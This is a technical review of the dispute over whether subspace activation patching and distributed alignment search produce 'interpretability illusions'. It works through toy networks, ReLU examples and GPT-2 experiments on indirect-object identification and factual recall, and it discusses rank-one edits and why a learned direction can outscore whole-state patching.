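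Wu and colleagues apply the test to unit 3, the direction that is supposed to be faithful. The row space of w₂ is the line through (0, 2, 1), so (0, 0, 1) splits into

v_null = (0, −0.4, 0.8) and v_row = (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The source state minus the base state is (4, 0, 4), and its dot product with v_row is 0.8. Adding 0.8·v_row to the base state raises the output from 1 to 1.8, while the full patch along unit 3 raises it from 1 to 5. Only 20% of the effect remains (0.8 out of 4), so by this test the faithful direction is an illusion too.

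They explain the result with the "data-induced submanifold", their term for the set of activations that some input can produce. Here it is the line through (1, 0, 1). A useful direction has to vary along this line, but the line need not be at right angles to the null space of the next weights, so even a good direction will usually have a null-space part. Wu and colleagues agree that the supposed illusions will be common in MLP layers, but regard them as facts about distributed representations, in which a network spreads information over many neurons. They think interpretability methods should be able to find them.

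They add that interchange interventions operate on this submanifold by construction. The base and source states, which supply the values, do lie on the line, but the patched states (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1) do not.

### The same test with unit-length directions

The figure of 1.8 depends on the length of v_row, which is about 0.45. The patching formula uses the direction twice, once to measure the difference between the runs and once to add it to the base state, so it multiplies the effect by the square of the vector's length, here about 0.2. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching along the subspace that v_row spans, which requires a vector of length one.

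The following calculation comes from neither paper. The row space of w₂ is a single line, so both row-space parts become the same vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5, when rescaled to unit length. Patching along this vector from input 5 into input 1 gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 3.2 + 1.8 = 5.

| Direction | Effect remaining, v_row as it is | Effect remaining, v_row rescaled to length one |
|---|---|---|
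| unit 3 (faithful) | 20% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 (illusory) | 40% | 100% |

Without rescaling, the faithful direction does worse on the test than the illusory one. Neither direction loses anything with rescaling, so the test result counts as evidence against an illusion for both.

A footnote by Wu and colleagues mentions that the original code does rescale the two parts, and argues that this makes the illusory effect of unit 3 even larger. They calculate that effect as

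((h_source − h_base)·v_null)(v_row·w₂)

and putting the rescaled vectors into this expression does raise it from 3.2 to 8. But the expression equals the difference between the two patches' outputs only if v_null and v_row add up to v, which they no longer do after rescaling. The actual difference is 5 − 5 = 0. Wu and colleagues are still right that the test cannot tell the two directions apart in this network, but with unit-length vectors it clears both instead of rejecting both.

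The test fails here because the next step has only one output. The single direction it reads carries the answer, so that direction cannot be dormant. If the network instead computed the pair (2h₂, h₃) and then added the two numbers, the function would be the same, but the row space of the first step would be the plane of units 2 and 3. The row-space part of the illusory direction would be unit 2 alone, which is always zero, so patching along it would do nothing. Unit 3 would lie entirely in the row space and keep its full effect. The test would then give the result that Makelov and colleagues want. An MLP layer's output matrix has hundreds of outputs, so the test can at least distinguish some directions there, but its result depends on which intermediate values count as real parts of the computation.

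### Rotating the hidden layer

Makelov and colleagues themselves concede that the labels in their example are artificial. In an appendix, they describe the same hidden layer with three new axes:

d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2

d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6

d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

On these axes, an input x gives the coordinates (x/√2, −3x/√6, 0), and the output is √2 times the first coordinate plus √3 times the third. The roles have swapped, and the illusory direction d₁ now carries the input to the output, while d₂ is disconnected and d₃ is dormant. The old unit 3 has no component along d₁. Two thirds of its squared length lie along d₂ and one third along d₃, so it is now the sum of a disconnected component and a dormant one.

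Which patch looks unnatural when values are checked one at a time also depends on the axes. In the original units, each entry of the faithful state (1, 0, 5) is ordinary, but the illusory state (3, 2, 1) is marginally unnatural because unit 2 is never 2 on a real input. On the rotated axes, every coordinate of (3, 2, 1) is ordinary, but (1, 0, 5) has a third coordinate of about 2.3, where natural states always have 0.

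Wu and colleagues rotate only units 1 and 2 and describe the network as computing

x − x + x

Patching from 5 into 1 changes the output by 4 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, by −4 along (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and by 4 along unit 3. These add up to 4, the effect of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that such sums hold approximately in general, and the sums are exact in a linear network. On this reading, the network copies its input to the output by two routes and cancels one copy. Wu and colleagues see this as a case of multiple abstraction, where more than one high-level description correctly predicts what the tested interventions do. Aligning every hidden variable instead of just one can rule out some descriptions, but they expect complex models to still have several correct ones.

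Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is algebraically possible but find it implausible for language models. Rotating the roles in a language model would mean mixing activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream, and considerable evidence suggests that attention heads and MLP layers do different jobs. They also think it unlikely that many strong features cancel almost exactly, although earlier work has found some cancellation between whole components. Finally, they argue that their construction would put an illusory direction in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate. Known circuits use few components, so it would be surprising if all those layers took part.

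Cancellation can also create the problem without any learned direction. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a network decides by the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and on every natural input h₁ = h₂. The base state is (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and the source state is (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Copying only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1), with y = −1. The decision flips, although on natural inputs it depends only on h₃ and h₄. The axis of h₂ is the sum, in equal parts, of a disconnected direction, along which h₁ and h₂ rise together, and a dormant one, along which they separate. This supports the remark by Wu and colleagues that ordinary activation patching can produce the same situation. Grant and colleagues also consider such exact balance unlikely in practice.

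The two sides are partly defending different claims. Both directions in the three-unit network perfectly satisfy the weaker claim, that patching a direction changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Whether information also travels through that direction on ordinary inputs depends on which units one accepts as real, and one cannot determine that from the network's behaviour. To make their case, Makelov and colleagues need evidence about the components of language models, which the toy network cannot provide.

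### Units that respond only to a patch

The three-unit network is linear, so none of its units has a threshold. Grant and colleagues build an example with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit stays off until its input passes a threshold. Four activations feed three such units:

r₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

r₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

r₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

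The score is r₁ + r₂ + r₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states, called A1, A2, B1 and B2 in the table. To turn a class-B state into class A, the patch adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | (r₁, r₂, r₃) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
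| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B1 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B2 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| average of A1 and A2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Both patches flip the class as intended. For B1, the flip comes entirely from r₃, which is zero on all four natural states. This is a hidden pathway, and a researcher who saw only the output would take the flip as confirmation that the network represents the class by the average difference.

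The patched B2 state is also a combination that no input produces, but the three units respond to it exactly as they do to A1, so everything after them receives a natural state. The same patch vector therefore acts through a hidden pathway on one input and an ordinary pathway on another.

Grant and colleagues then move the patched state to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A, which contains all weighted averages of the class's natural states. This removes the flip, and they conclude that leaving the natural states caused it. Their numbers do not support this inference. The convex hull here is the line segment between A1 and A2, and its midpoint, the average in the last row, is the nearest point to each patched state. The midpoint has a score of 0, so the network does not assign it to class A, although every other point on the segment has a positive score. The flip of B2 also disappears,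 even though it used no hidden pathway. Points in the convex hull of natural states need not be natural, and moving an activation there can create a new problem.

### Harmless combinations and delayed effects

Some combinations that never occur naturally do no damage. To describe them, Grant and colleagues extend the idea of a null space from one matrix to any later computation ψ. For a set X of activations, the behavioural null space is

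N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

This space contains every change that can be added to any activation in X without altering the result of ψ. They call a divergence from natural states harmless if it lies in this space and the claim concerns only the result of ψ. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in ways the experiment does not detect. The same divergence can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another, because a change that does not affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer, and so matter for a claim about that layer.

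Their example of a harmless combination is a "behaviourally binary" variable, which affects later computation only through its sign. Suppose two variables a and b rise together, with values (1, 1) on one input and (3, 3) on another, and the network uses b only to check whether it is positive. Copying b from the first input into the second gives (3, 1). If a and b always rise together, no input produces this pair, but the output stays the same because b is still positive. The patch shows that this change in b has no effect, and rejecting it because the values never occur together would discard a valid result.

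Grant and colleagues also turn the idea into a procedure that estimates the natural states near a patched activation, takes the difference v between the patched activation and its projection onto them, and adds v to many other natural states. The procedure counts v as harmless if the output never changes by more than a small tolerance.

In the three-unit network, whether a patch counts as harmful depends on which natural states it is compared with. Measured from (5, 0, 5), the state that an input of 5 produces, the faithful patch differs by (−4, 0, 0) and the illusory patch by (−2, 2, −4). Neither difference changes the output, so both are harmless. Measured from the nearest point on the whole line of natural states, the differences are (−2, 0, 2) and (1, 2, −1), which change the output by 2 and 3, so both are harmful. Neither choice distinguishes the faithful patch from the illusory one.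 The procedure finds changes that affect the output, but it does not determine which of two effective directions the network normally uses.

A patch can also look harmless in the tested prompts and cause a change elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the ReLU network with a context value c and three output scores:

A: r₁ + r₂ + 0.5r₃

B: 0.25

C: r₃ + c − 1

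The network gives the answer with the highest score, and A wins ties with B. After the patch on B1, the scores are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and c − 0.5 for C. If c is 0, the network answers A, as the researcher intended. Once c exceeds 0.75, it answers C. On the four natural states, C cannot win until c exceeds 1.25, because r₃ is zero. (Grant and colleagues give this limit as 1, but their own scores imply 1.25.) In a context where c is 1, the patched network gives an answer that no natural state would give, and a researcher who tested only c = 0 would not see this.

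Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null space and repeat their patches in different contexts. They also suggest checking which ReLU units a patch turns on, which would immediately reveal r₃, even in contexts where the final answer looks right.

### Joining two unrelated concepts

All these examples involve a pathway that is silent or cancelled on natural inputs. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that a patch can mislead without such a pathway. The patch needs only one direction that separates inputs by a feature and another that steers the output, even if the network never connects the two.

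They illustrate this with an imaginary language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. They add one neuron to an exact copy of the model. The neuron encodes whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing weights, so the copy behaves the same as the original on every sentence. Yet patching the copy along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction for singular or plural can make the subject's gender control whether the verb is "is" or "are".

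Suppose the neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the value along the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" then gives (−2, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). Patching from the second into the first along (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 1). The later layers read only the second coordinate, which now has its ordinary value for a plural subject, so the model continues with "are", as it would for a sentence about men. No hidden pathway is involved, and the patched state is harmless in the sense of Grant and colleagues, but the conclusion that gender controls the verb is false.

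Sutter and colleagues contrast their steering direction, which is active in ordinary use, with Makelov and colleagues' dormant direction. Whether a direction is dormant depends on the stated distribution. The number direction is dormant if the distribution contains only singular subjects, because it never varies, but becomes active if plural subjects are included. In this imaginary model, the null-space test would detect the trick because nothing reads the added neuron. In a real model, later layers may use the gender direction for other purposes, such as choosing a pronoun, so it need not lie in any null space.

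Sutter and colleagues report that, in trained models, DAS finds parasite features in subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition. They agree with Wu and colleagues that using a null space is not a fault in itself, but conclude that predicting the output correctly under intervention is necessary, though not sufficient, for a feature to be faithful.

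## Experiments on learned subspaces in GPT-2

The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is known, so it provides a firmer basis for examining the dispute over the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues used it to test whether DAS can find a direction that seems to work in a component the model hardly uses for the task.

### The task and the name-order signal

The prompts here look like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the answer is "Mary" whichever name comes first in the opening sentence.

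Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped the circuit, found four S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0). These heads write a signal into the residual stream at the last token. Most of the signal concerns name order, roughly whether to ignore the first name or the second. The Name Movers in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to select which name to attend to.

Name order has only two values, so a single direction might carry it. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in each of two places, both at the last token:

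- the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP, to which Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant role in the task
- the residual stream after layer 8, which collects the output of all the S-Inhibition heads before the Name Movers read it

They trained the directions on several hundred pairs of prompts from two sentence templates. Training rewarded the correct name if both prompts had the same name order, and the repeated name if the orders differed. They tested the directions on a third template with new names, objects and places, using pairs that differed only in name order.

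Both prompts in a test pair have the answer "Mary", yet a successful patch makes the model say "John". Suppose the source prompt begins with Mary and the base prompt with John. In the source run, the signal makes the Name Movers ignore the second name. In the base prompt the second name is Mary, so after the patch they attend to John instead. The last token carries the source prompt's name order, while the earlier positions hold the names in the base prompt's order. Copying the whole layer from the source run would be a complete cut and would reproduce that run's answer, "Mary". The experiment therefore requires a jointly unnatural combination of activations across positions, even when it patches the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful.

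The usual rescaled logit difference doesn't work here, because the base and source runs have nearly the same logit difference and the denominator would be close to zero. Makelov and colleagues instead use the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

FLDD = 1 − LD_patched / LD_base

LD is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. An FLDD of 0% means patching leaves LD unchanged, and 100% means the model no longer prefers either name. Another reported metric, IIA, is here the share of patched runs in which the model gives the repeated name.

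### Results for the two directions

| Patched at the last token | FLDD | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| row-space part of the MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| null-space part of the MLP direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| row-space part of the residual direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
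| null-space part of the residual direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Copying the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, but copying one direction from the same layer removed almost half of its preference for that name. On average, GPT-2 small favours the correct name by 3.3 logits, or odds of about 27 to 1. Reducing that difference by 46.7% leaves odds of about 6 to 1, so the answer rarely changes.

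The null-space part of the MLP direction has no effect on its own, as follows from the algebra. The row-space part keeps only 29% of the effect (13.5 out of 46.7). The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts for an illusory direction.

Neither side estimates how much each part contributes to the patch's effect, but these figures allow a rough calculation. The patch moves the MLP's output along the row-space part by an amount that depends on how far the two runs differ along both parts. Assuming the effect is roughly linear, differences along the null-space part, which the MLP's output matrix ignores, account for about 84% of this movement if the row-space test used a vector of length one, or 71% if it used the shorter vector.

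The result also holds for larger subspaces. A 100-dimensional DAS subspace in the MLP had an FLDD of 62% and an IIA of 13%. Makelov and colleagues then split each of its 100 basis vectors into null-space and row-space parts and patched all 200 resulting directions. This larger subspace contains the original one, yet FLDD fell to 17% and IIA to 2%. The same happens in the three-unit network when a patch copies units 1 and 2 separately instead of only their sum. The equivalent split in the residual stream hardly changed FLDD (190% to 200%) or IIA (89% to 86%).

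### What the MLP writes before and after the patch

To see how the MLP direction works, Makelov and colleagues derived a third direction from the Name Movers. They computed the gradient of the difference between a Name Mover's attention scores for the two names, with respect to the residual stream after layer 8, and averaged it over many prompts and three heads. Moving the residual stream along this direction shifts attention from one name to the other as fast as possible.

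They then measured the projection of the MLP's output onto the gradient direction. On unpatched prompts, this projection depended only weakly on name order. After the patch, the dependence was strong and had the opposite sign. The patched MLP was sending the Name Movers a signal it does not normally send on these prompts, and Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch takes activations off distribution.

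This departure is visible in the MLP's output alone, so marginal naturalness fails at that site. It cannot be detected from the value along the patched direction in the hidden layer, because that value came from the source run.

The state may look less unusual downstream. The Name Movers read the residual stream, where the S-Inhibition heads have already written the base prompt's name order. The patched MLP output opposes that signal, so the sum probably lies between the values typical of the two orders. This would fit the MLP direction's FLDD, which is a third of the residual direction's. The measurement also covers only sentences from this task, and the MLP may well write along the gradient direction on other text.

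Makelov and colleagues also found that the null-space part of the MLP direction separated the name orders on natural prompts much more clearly than the row-space part did. They take this as a sign that the row-space part is relatively dormant. Wu and colleagues object that correlated activations cannot support strong causal claims. They cite work on GPT-2 XL in which neurons that correlated strongly with a concept had little or no effect on tasks that use it.

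The objection is right in general but only slightly weakens the argument here. The null-space part is claimed to correlate with name order and have no effect, and the lack of effect follows from the weights. The evidence about the row-space part includes patches as well as correlations.

### Validating the residual-stream direction

The null-space test is harder to apply to the residual stream, because Makelov and colleagues found no direction there that leaves all later components unaffected. Instead, they treated as the null space everything outside the 192 dimensions (out of 768) that the query matrices of three Name Movers read. The residual direction has 91% of its length in those 192 dimensions, compared with about 50% for a random direction. Removing the part outside them lowered FLDD only from 140.7% to 127.5%. The substitute is imperfect, since that part still has an effect of 13.9%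 on its own, presumably because other components read it.

Two other checks give more evidence about the mechanism. The residual direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient direction, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. DAS found the residual direction by optimising the model's output, while the gradient direction comes from the attention scores of heads that earlier work had identified by other means. Patching the gradient direction, which requires no DAS training, gave an FLDD of 111.5% and an IIA of 45.1%.

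Makelov and colleagues also checked which components write to the residual direction. Only the S-Inhibition heads wrote different amounts for the two name orders, so the direction receives its signal from the expected heads and passes it to the expected readers. They report that the direction also generalises to ordinary web text, but the evidence for this is weaker because they illustrate it with selected passages on which the direction took extreme values.

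They recommend running DAS in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it, so a patch there replaces the S-Inhibition signal. That signal can reach the Name Movers without entering an MLP, so a patch to the MLP can add a second signal alongside the original.

The argument applies only to the patched position. Later layers still read the names directly from earlier positions, and this experiment depends on that. The argument also does not rule out a direction that combines two unrelated features, as in the example of gender and verb agreement.

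### Whether 4.2% is a failure or an illusion

Wu and colleagues compare the IIA of 4.2% with the model's 91.6% accuracy on the task and conclude that DAS found no relevant structure in the MLP. They routinely see much higher IIA in their own work, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in the Alpaca model. On this reading, DAS worked as it should, because the low IIA correctly indicated that the MLP holds little information about name order.

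They also argue that FLDD can mislead. If a model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, FLDD is about 50% although the behaviour has hardly changed. The arithmetic is correct, but the example assumes an almost undecided model, while GPT-2 small typically starts with odds of 27 to 1 for the correct name. A more practical weakness is that FLDD is an average of ratios, so a few prompts with a very small LD_base can distort it. Reporting the change in logits as well would show whether this happened.

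Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD because the model spreads the name-order signal over several components. Four heads write the signal and three others do most of the reading, so changing one component seldom changes the answer. They point out that changing three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change it, which assumes that the effects are additive.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues trained single DAS directions on 200 pairs of prompts and largely reproduced the original IIA figures. They found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the layer-8 MLP. IIA was 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8 and 48% in the output of that layer's attention, so most of the name-order information enters through attention in layer 8. A single direction trained jointly on 16 earlier token positions at layer 7 gave only 3%.

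Directions trained separately on each attention head of layer 8 all scored 0%, including those for heads 6 and 10, which the circuit study had identified as carriers of the signal. When training used all the heads except one, leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered the score most. Heads 6 and 10 together scored less than 20%. Layer 9 behaved similarly. Its head 9, the strongest Name Mover, scored 0% alone for the identity of the correct name, but leaving it out lowered the score most.

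Wu and colleagues conclude that the model distributes this information across many heads. Their results also show that a component with an IIA near zero can still contribute. Head 6 scores 0% by itself but is among the most important heads when the others are present. The MLP direction's score of 4.2% is therefore compatible with a partial effect on the output, which is what FLDD measures.

Patching the MLP direction has 38% of the effect of patching the whole residual stream when measured by FLDD, but 8% when measured by IIA. A researcher who counts a component only when patching it changes answers would have dismissed the MLP, while one who looks for partial contributions, as circuit studies often do, could have added it to the circuit by mistake.

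In the reply, DAS scored 0% on the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer and reached 4% only in the hidden activations, where the large null space is. This fits the account of Makelov and colleagues, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence. Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns how many dimensions to patch, reached only 1% in the hidden activations.

### Factual recall with one direction per pair

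Makelov and colleagues ran a second experiment on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. They selected 40 pairs of facts from the CounterFact dataset that the model recalls correctly, covering eight relations. For each pair and each layer, they trained a DAS direction in the MLP's hidden activations at the last token of the subject. For example, they aimed to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by using an activation from the Colosseum prompt.

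Patching along the learned directions often changed the fact the model recalled. Patching only their row-space part removed the effect, and patching the entire MLP layer had a negligible effect on the logits. In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues add that the difference between the two subjects' activations has a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part of the direction and about 0.4 with the row-space part. The second value is close to its maximum of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, because the two parts are orthogonal.

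Wu and colleagues say they would not endorse this design. A direction trained on a single pair only has to implement the hypothesis "return the source answer", and they suspect many directions can do that. Makelov and colleagues also tested each direction on the pair they trained it on, so nothing indicates that it would work for other facts.

Both criticisms are fair, and they limit what the experiment can establish. It is still a counterexample to the inference that a layer stores a fact because a patch along one of its directions changes the model's output for that fact. But the experiment does not measure how often DAS would find such directions if researchers trained it on many facts and tested it on new ones.

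### The link to rank-one edits

A rank-one edit changes a fact permanently by adding a simple matrix to an MLP's output weights:

W′ = W + abᵀ

The vector b determines which activations trigger the edit, and the edit adds the vector a to the MLP's output. ROME, a well-known method of this kind, chooses a and b so that the model gives a new answer for one subject while the outputs for other activations change as little as possible.

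Makelov and colleagues prove that every one-dimensional patch has a matching edit. A patch along v changes the MLP's output by

((h_source − h_base)·v) Wv

On the same activation, the edit changes the output by (b·h_base)a. This equals the change from the patch if a is the expression above and b·h_base = 1. Many vectors b satisfy this condition, and ROME's criterion selects one. Unlike the patch, the edit applies at every token, but in tests the two had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions.

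The converse holds only approximately. Starting from a ROME edit, they looked for a vector v, of any length, for which replacing each activation x with x − (v·x)v has a similar effect. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the effects matched closely on all their measures. When they removed the null-space part of v, the intervention almost stopped working. Its rewrite score, which is 1 when the model becomes certain of the new answer, fell below 0.001.

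This is because an edit uses one vector, b, to detect the subject and another, a, to write the answer, while the patch-like intervention must use v for both. For Wv to point along a, the row-space part of v must point in a particular direction. The null-space part doesn't affect Wv, so it is fitted to make v·x track b·x. None of this requires the layer to have stored the original fact.

Makelov and colleagues use this to explain why ROME can edit facts in layers that do not seem to store them, as Hase and colleagues had found. An edit is supposed to change the model, so activating a dormant direction is not a flaw in the edit. But a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues judged the edits only by the rewrite score and the overall size of the change, and did not check whether related facts changed as they should.

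### How common such directions are

Makelov and colleagues claim that illusory directions are common in MLP layers. For this to hold, the MLP must be able to write along the residual direction that carries the feature, which it can do because its output matrix has full rank. Some direction in that matrix's null space must also correlate with the feature. The MLP takes the residual stream as input, so its hidden activations should retain the feature unless the nonlinearity destroys it.

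To test the second requirement, they compared the geometry of activations before the nonlinearity with the geometry of their null-space part afterwards, using dot products between differences of activations on web text. The earlier dot products predicted the later ones well, with an r² of about 0.8 or more in every layer except the first. They prove that if the two sets of dot products were exactly proportional, any two classes that a flat boundary separates before the nonlinearity would remain separable after it.

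Another experiment trained a linear classifier on the MLP's hidden activations to detect whether a random direction had been added to or subtracted from the residual stream. The classifier was right 83% of the time when the change was 0.1% of the residual vector's length, and 99.6% of the time when it was 10%.

These tests support the claim that the ingredients exist in GPT-2 small. They do not show how large the resulting effects are, or how often DAS would find such a direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller than that of changing the feature in the input, and they demonstrate it in only two tasks.

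In a more direct experiment, they created a layer-8 MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real MLP's. They left the real MLP in place because replacing it might have ruined the model. They trained a DAS direction on the random MLP's activations, patched along it, and added only the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This direction reduced the logit difference even more than the one from the trained MLP.

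An MLP with random weights has learned nothing about names, but it can still pass on correlations from the residual stream, and its output matrix can write in any direction. This is apparently enough for DAS to succeed. The success of the original MLP direction is therefore not evidence that training gave this layer a role in the task. Wu and colleagues do not discuss the random-weight result in their reply.

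### The published versions and the remaining disagreement

Atticus Geiger, the first author of the paper that introduced DAS, is an author of both the reply and the ICLR 2024 version of the paper it criticises. The December 2023 version of the criticised paper does not list him as an author, but acknowledges his help with the writing and his pushback on its framing.

The main results on indirect object identification are the same in both versions, but the claims around them differ. In the 2023 version, Makelov and colleagues write that the aims of manipulating behaviour and attributing it to a subspace "diverge". In the ICLR version, they attribute the problem to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions. They also replace a full section of theoretical and empirical arguments that illusions are prevalent with an "informal argument", which they say is not a proof. They omit the discussion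 of why the phenomenon deserves to be called an illusion and refer readers to the longer paper.

In the ICLR version, Makelov and colleagues write that the effect seems "strongest when overfitting to a small dataset". This fits the factual-recall experiment, where each direction was trained on one pair of facts. The overfitting test in the longer version supports this claim less clearly. DAS directions trained on only two names did much better on those names than on new ones, but even on the training names they had little effect in layers far from layer 8.

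The table caption in the ICLR version describes an FLDD of 100% as no change, but the same paper defines FLDD so that 0% means no change.

Both sides agree that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the name-order signal and that the layer-8 MLP contributes little to it. They also agree that DAS can find useful directions, that directions with a large null-space component will be common in MLP layers, and that good results on the training examples are not enough.

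Wu and colleagues would count a direction with high IIA on held-out prompts as a real discovery about the network's causal structure, whatever its relation to the null space. Makelov and colleagues would still want to know which components write to the direction and which read it. The informative case would be an MLP direction that changes most answers on new prompts but loses its effect when the null-space part is removed, and neither paper reports one. The indirect-object direction generalises to new prompts but rarely changes the answer. The factual-recall directions often change the answer, but neither paper tests them on new facts.

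## Learned subspaces compared with patching the whole state

In the GPT-2 experiments, patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream. This is puzzling because the whole residual stream includes that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz, who studied this pattern in November 2026, argue that most of the extra effect comes from the objective used to train the direction. A researcher who treats a larger effect as stronger evidence would instead conclude that the learned direction isolates the concept better than the full vector does.

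### Published scores above the whole-state patch

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammar tasks. In one task, the base prompt "The author near the senators" should be followed by "is" and the source prompt "The authors near the senators" by "are". Arora et al. patched one direction at a time in the residual stream of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured how far each patch moved the log odds towards the source answer. A method's score is its effect at the best position in each layer, averaged over layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, DAS scored 10.74 and the next best method, a linear probe, scored 3.66.

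The benchmark also includes scores for whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published DAS scores by the whole-state scores and found a median ratio between 2.1 and 3.1, depending on model size. DAS scored higher than the whole-state patch in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. The other six methods did so in 112 of 1,740 entries.

They also found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source prompts, which matters in 19 of the 29 tasks. After they fixed this and reran those tasks on the five smallest models, simple methods, such as the average difference between two classes, rose to about the level of whole-state patching. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high, so the bug does not explain the excess.

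Arora and colleagues suspected that DAS benefits from seeing the model's outputs during training, so they ran a control in which the two answers were the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". They then subtracted each method's control score from its real score. After this correction, the linear probe beat DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters. DAS also found effects in a newly initialised model.

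The other published case concerns movie reviews. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) trained a single DAS direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4b. At its best layer, the direction scored 109.8% on the rescaled logit difference, while four other methods scored between 63% and 74%. Their code patches the direction at every position of a layer. These positions form a complete cut, so copying the whole state there gives exactly 100%.

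This case is weaker than it looks. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code on seven models and calculated error bands that account for picking the best of many layers. For Pythia-1.4b they obtained 114.7%, with a band from 85.0% to 137.4%. The band includes 100% in six models and lies below it in the seventh. Pythia-410m scored 198.8%, and its band includes 100% only because of a correction for the small number of prompts. The code also trains the direction only at the adjective but measures the score at a different site.

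### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

Let z again be the logit difference, and let Δ = h_source − h_base be the difference between the two runs' vectors at the patched site. If the vector changes by a small amount v, then z changes by about w·v, where w is the gradient of z at that site. Patching along a direction d of length one changes the vector by (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

e(d) ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ)

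Now take a full set of directions d₁, …, dₙ at right angles to each other. Together their patches add up to Δ, so

e(d₁) + … + e(dₙ) ≈ w·Δ ≈ G

where G is the effect of whole-state patching. This is the decomposition that Tanyel and Ayvaz prove. It is a first-order result, meaning that it ignores curvature, and it holds however the directions were chosen. One part exceeds the whole exactly when the effects of the remaining parts add up to less than zero.

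Suppose a site has two coordinates, x and y, and later layers compute z = 3x − 2y. The base run gives (0, 0) and the source run gives (1, 1).

| Copied from the source run | State | z |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x only | (1, 0) | 3 |
| y only | (0, 1) | −2 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1 |

In the source run, y cancels most of the effect of x. Patching x alone leaves y at its base value, so the cancellation disappears and z rises to 3. The excess comes from a mismatch between the patched and unpatched parts of the same vector.

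This mismatch may or may not involve a dormant direction. The same function can be written as

z = ½(x + y) + 2½(x − y)

If every prompt in the stated distribution gives x = y, then no prompt produces (1, 0), and the difference direction is dormant because x − y is always zero on natural inputs. If some prompts do produce (1, 0), the patched state is natural and no dormant direction is involved. The three effects are 3, −2 and 1 in both cases, so we cannot tell the cases apart by effect size.

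Patching an illusory direction does not always have a larger effect than patching the whole state. In the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, patching the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as patching all three units, so comparing the sizes of the two effects would not reveal the illusion.

### The range of possible effects

For a single pair of prompts, the effect of one direction can lie anywhere between

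½(w·Δ − |w||Δ|) and ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

In the example above, this range runs from −2.05 to 3.05, so patching x alone comes close to the maximum. Patching along the direction halfway between w and Δ gives the maximum, because this direction combines what differs between the runs with what later layers read. In the three-unit network, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along such a direction would give an output of about 9.3, although the source run gives 5.

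A learned direction has to serve many pairs at once. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore average over pairs, using the matrix

M = average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ)

The mean effect of a direction d is then dᵀMd. It ranges from the smallest eigenvalue of M to the largest, and the mean effect of patching the whole state is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Researchers can compute this range before training anything.

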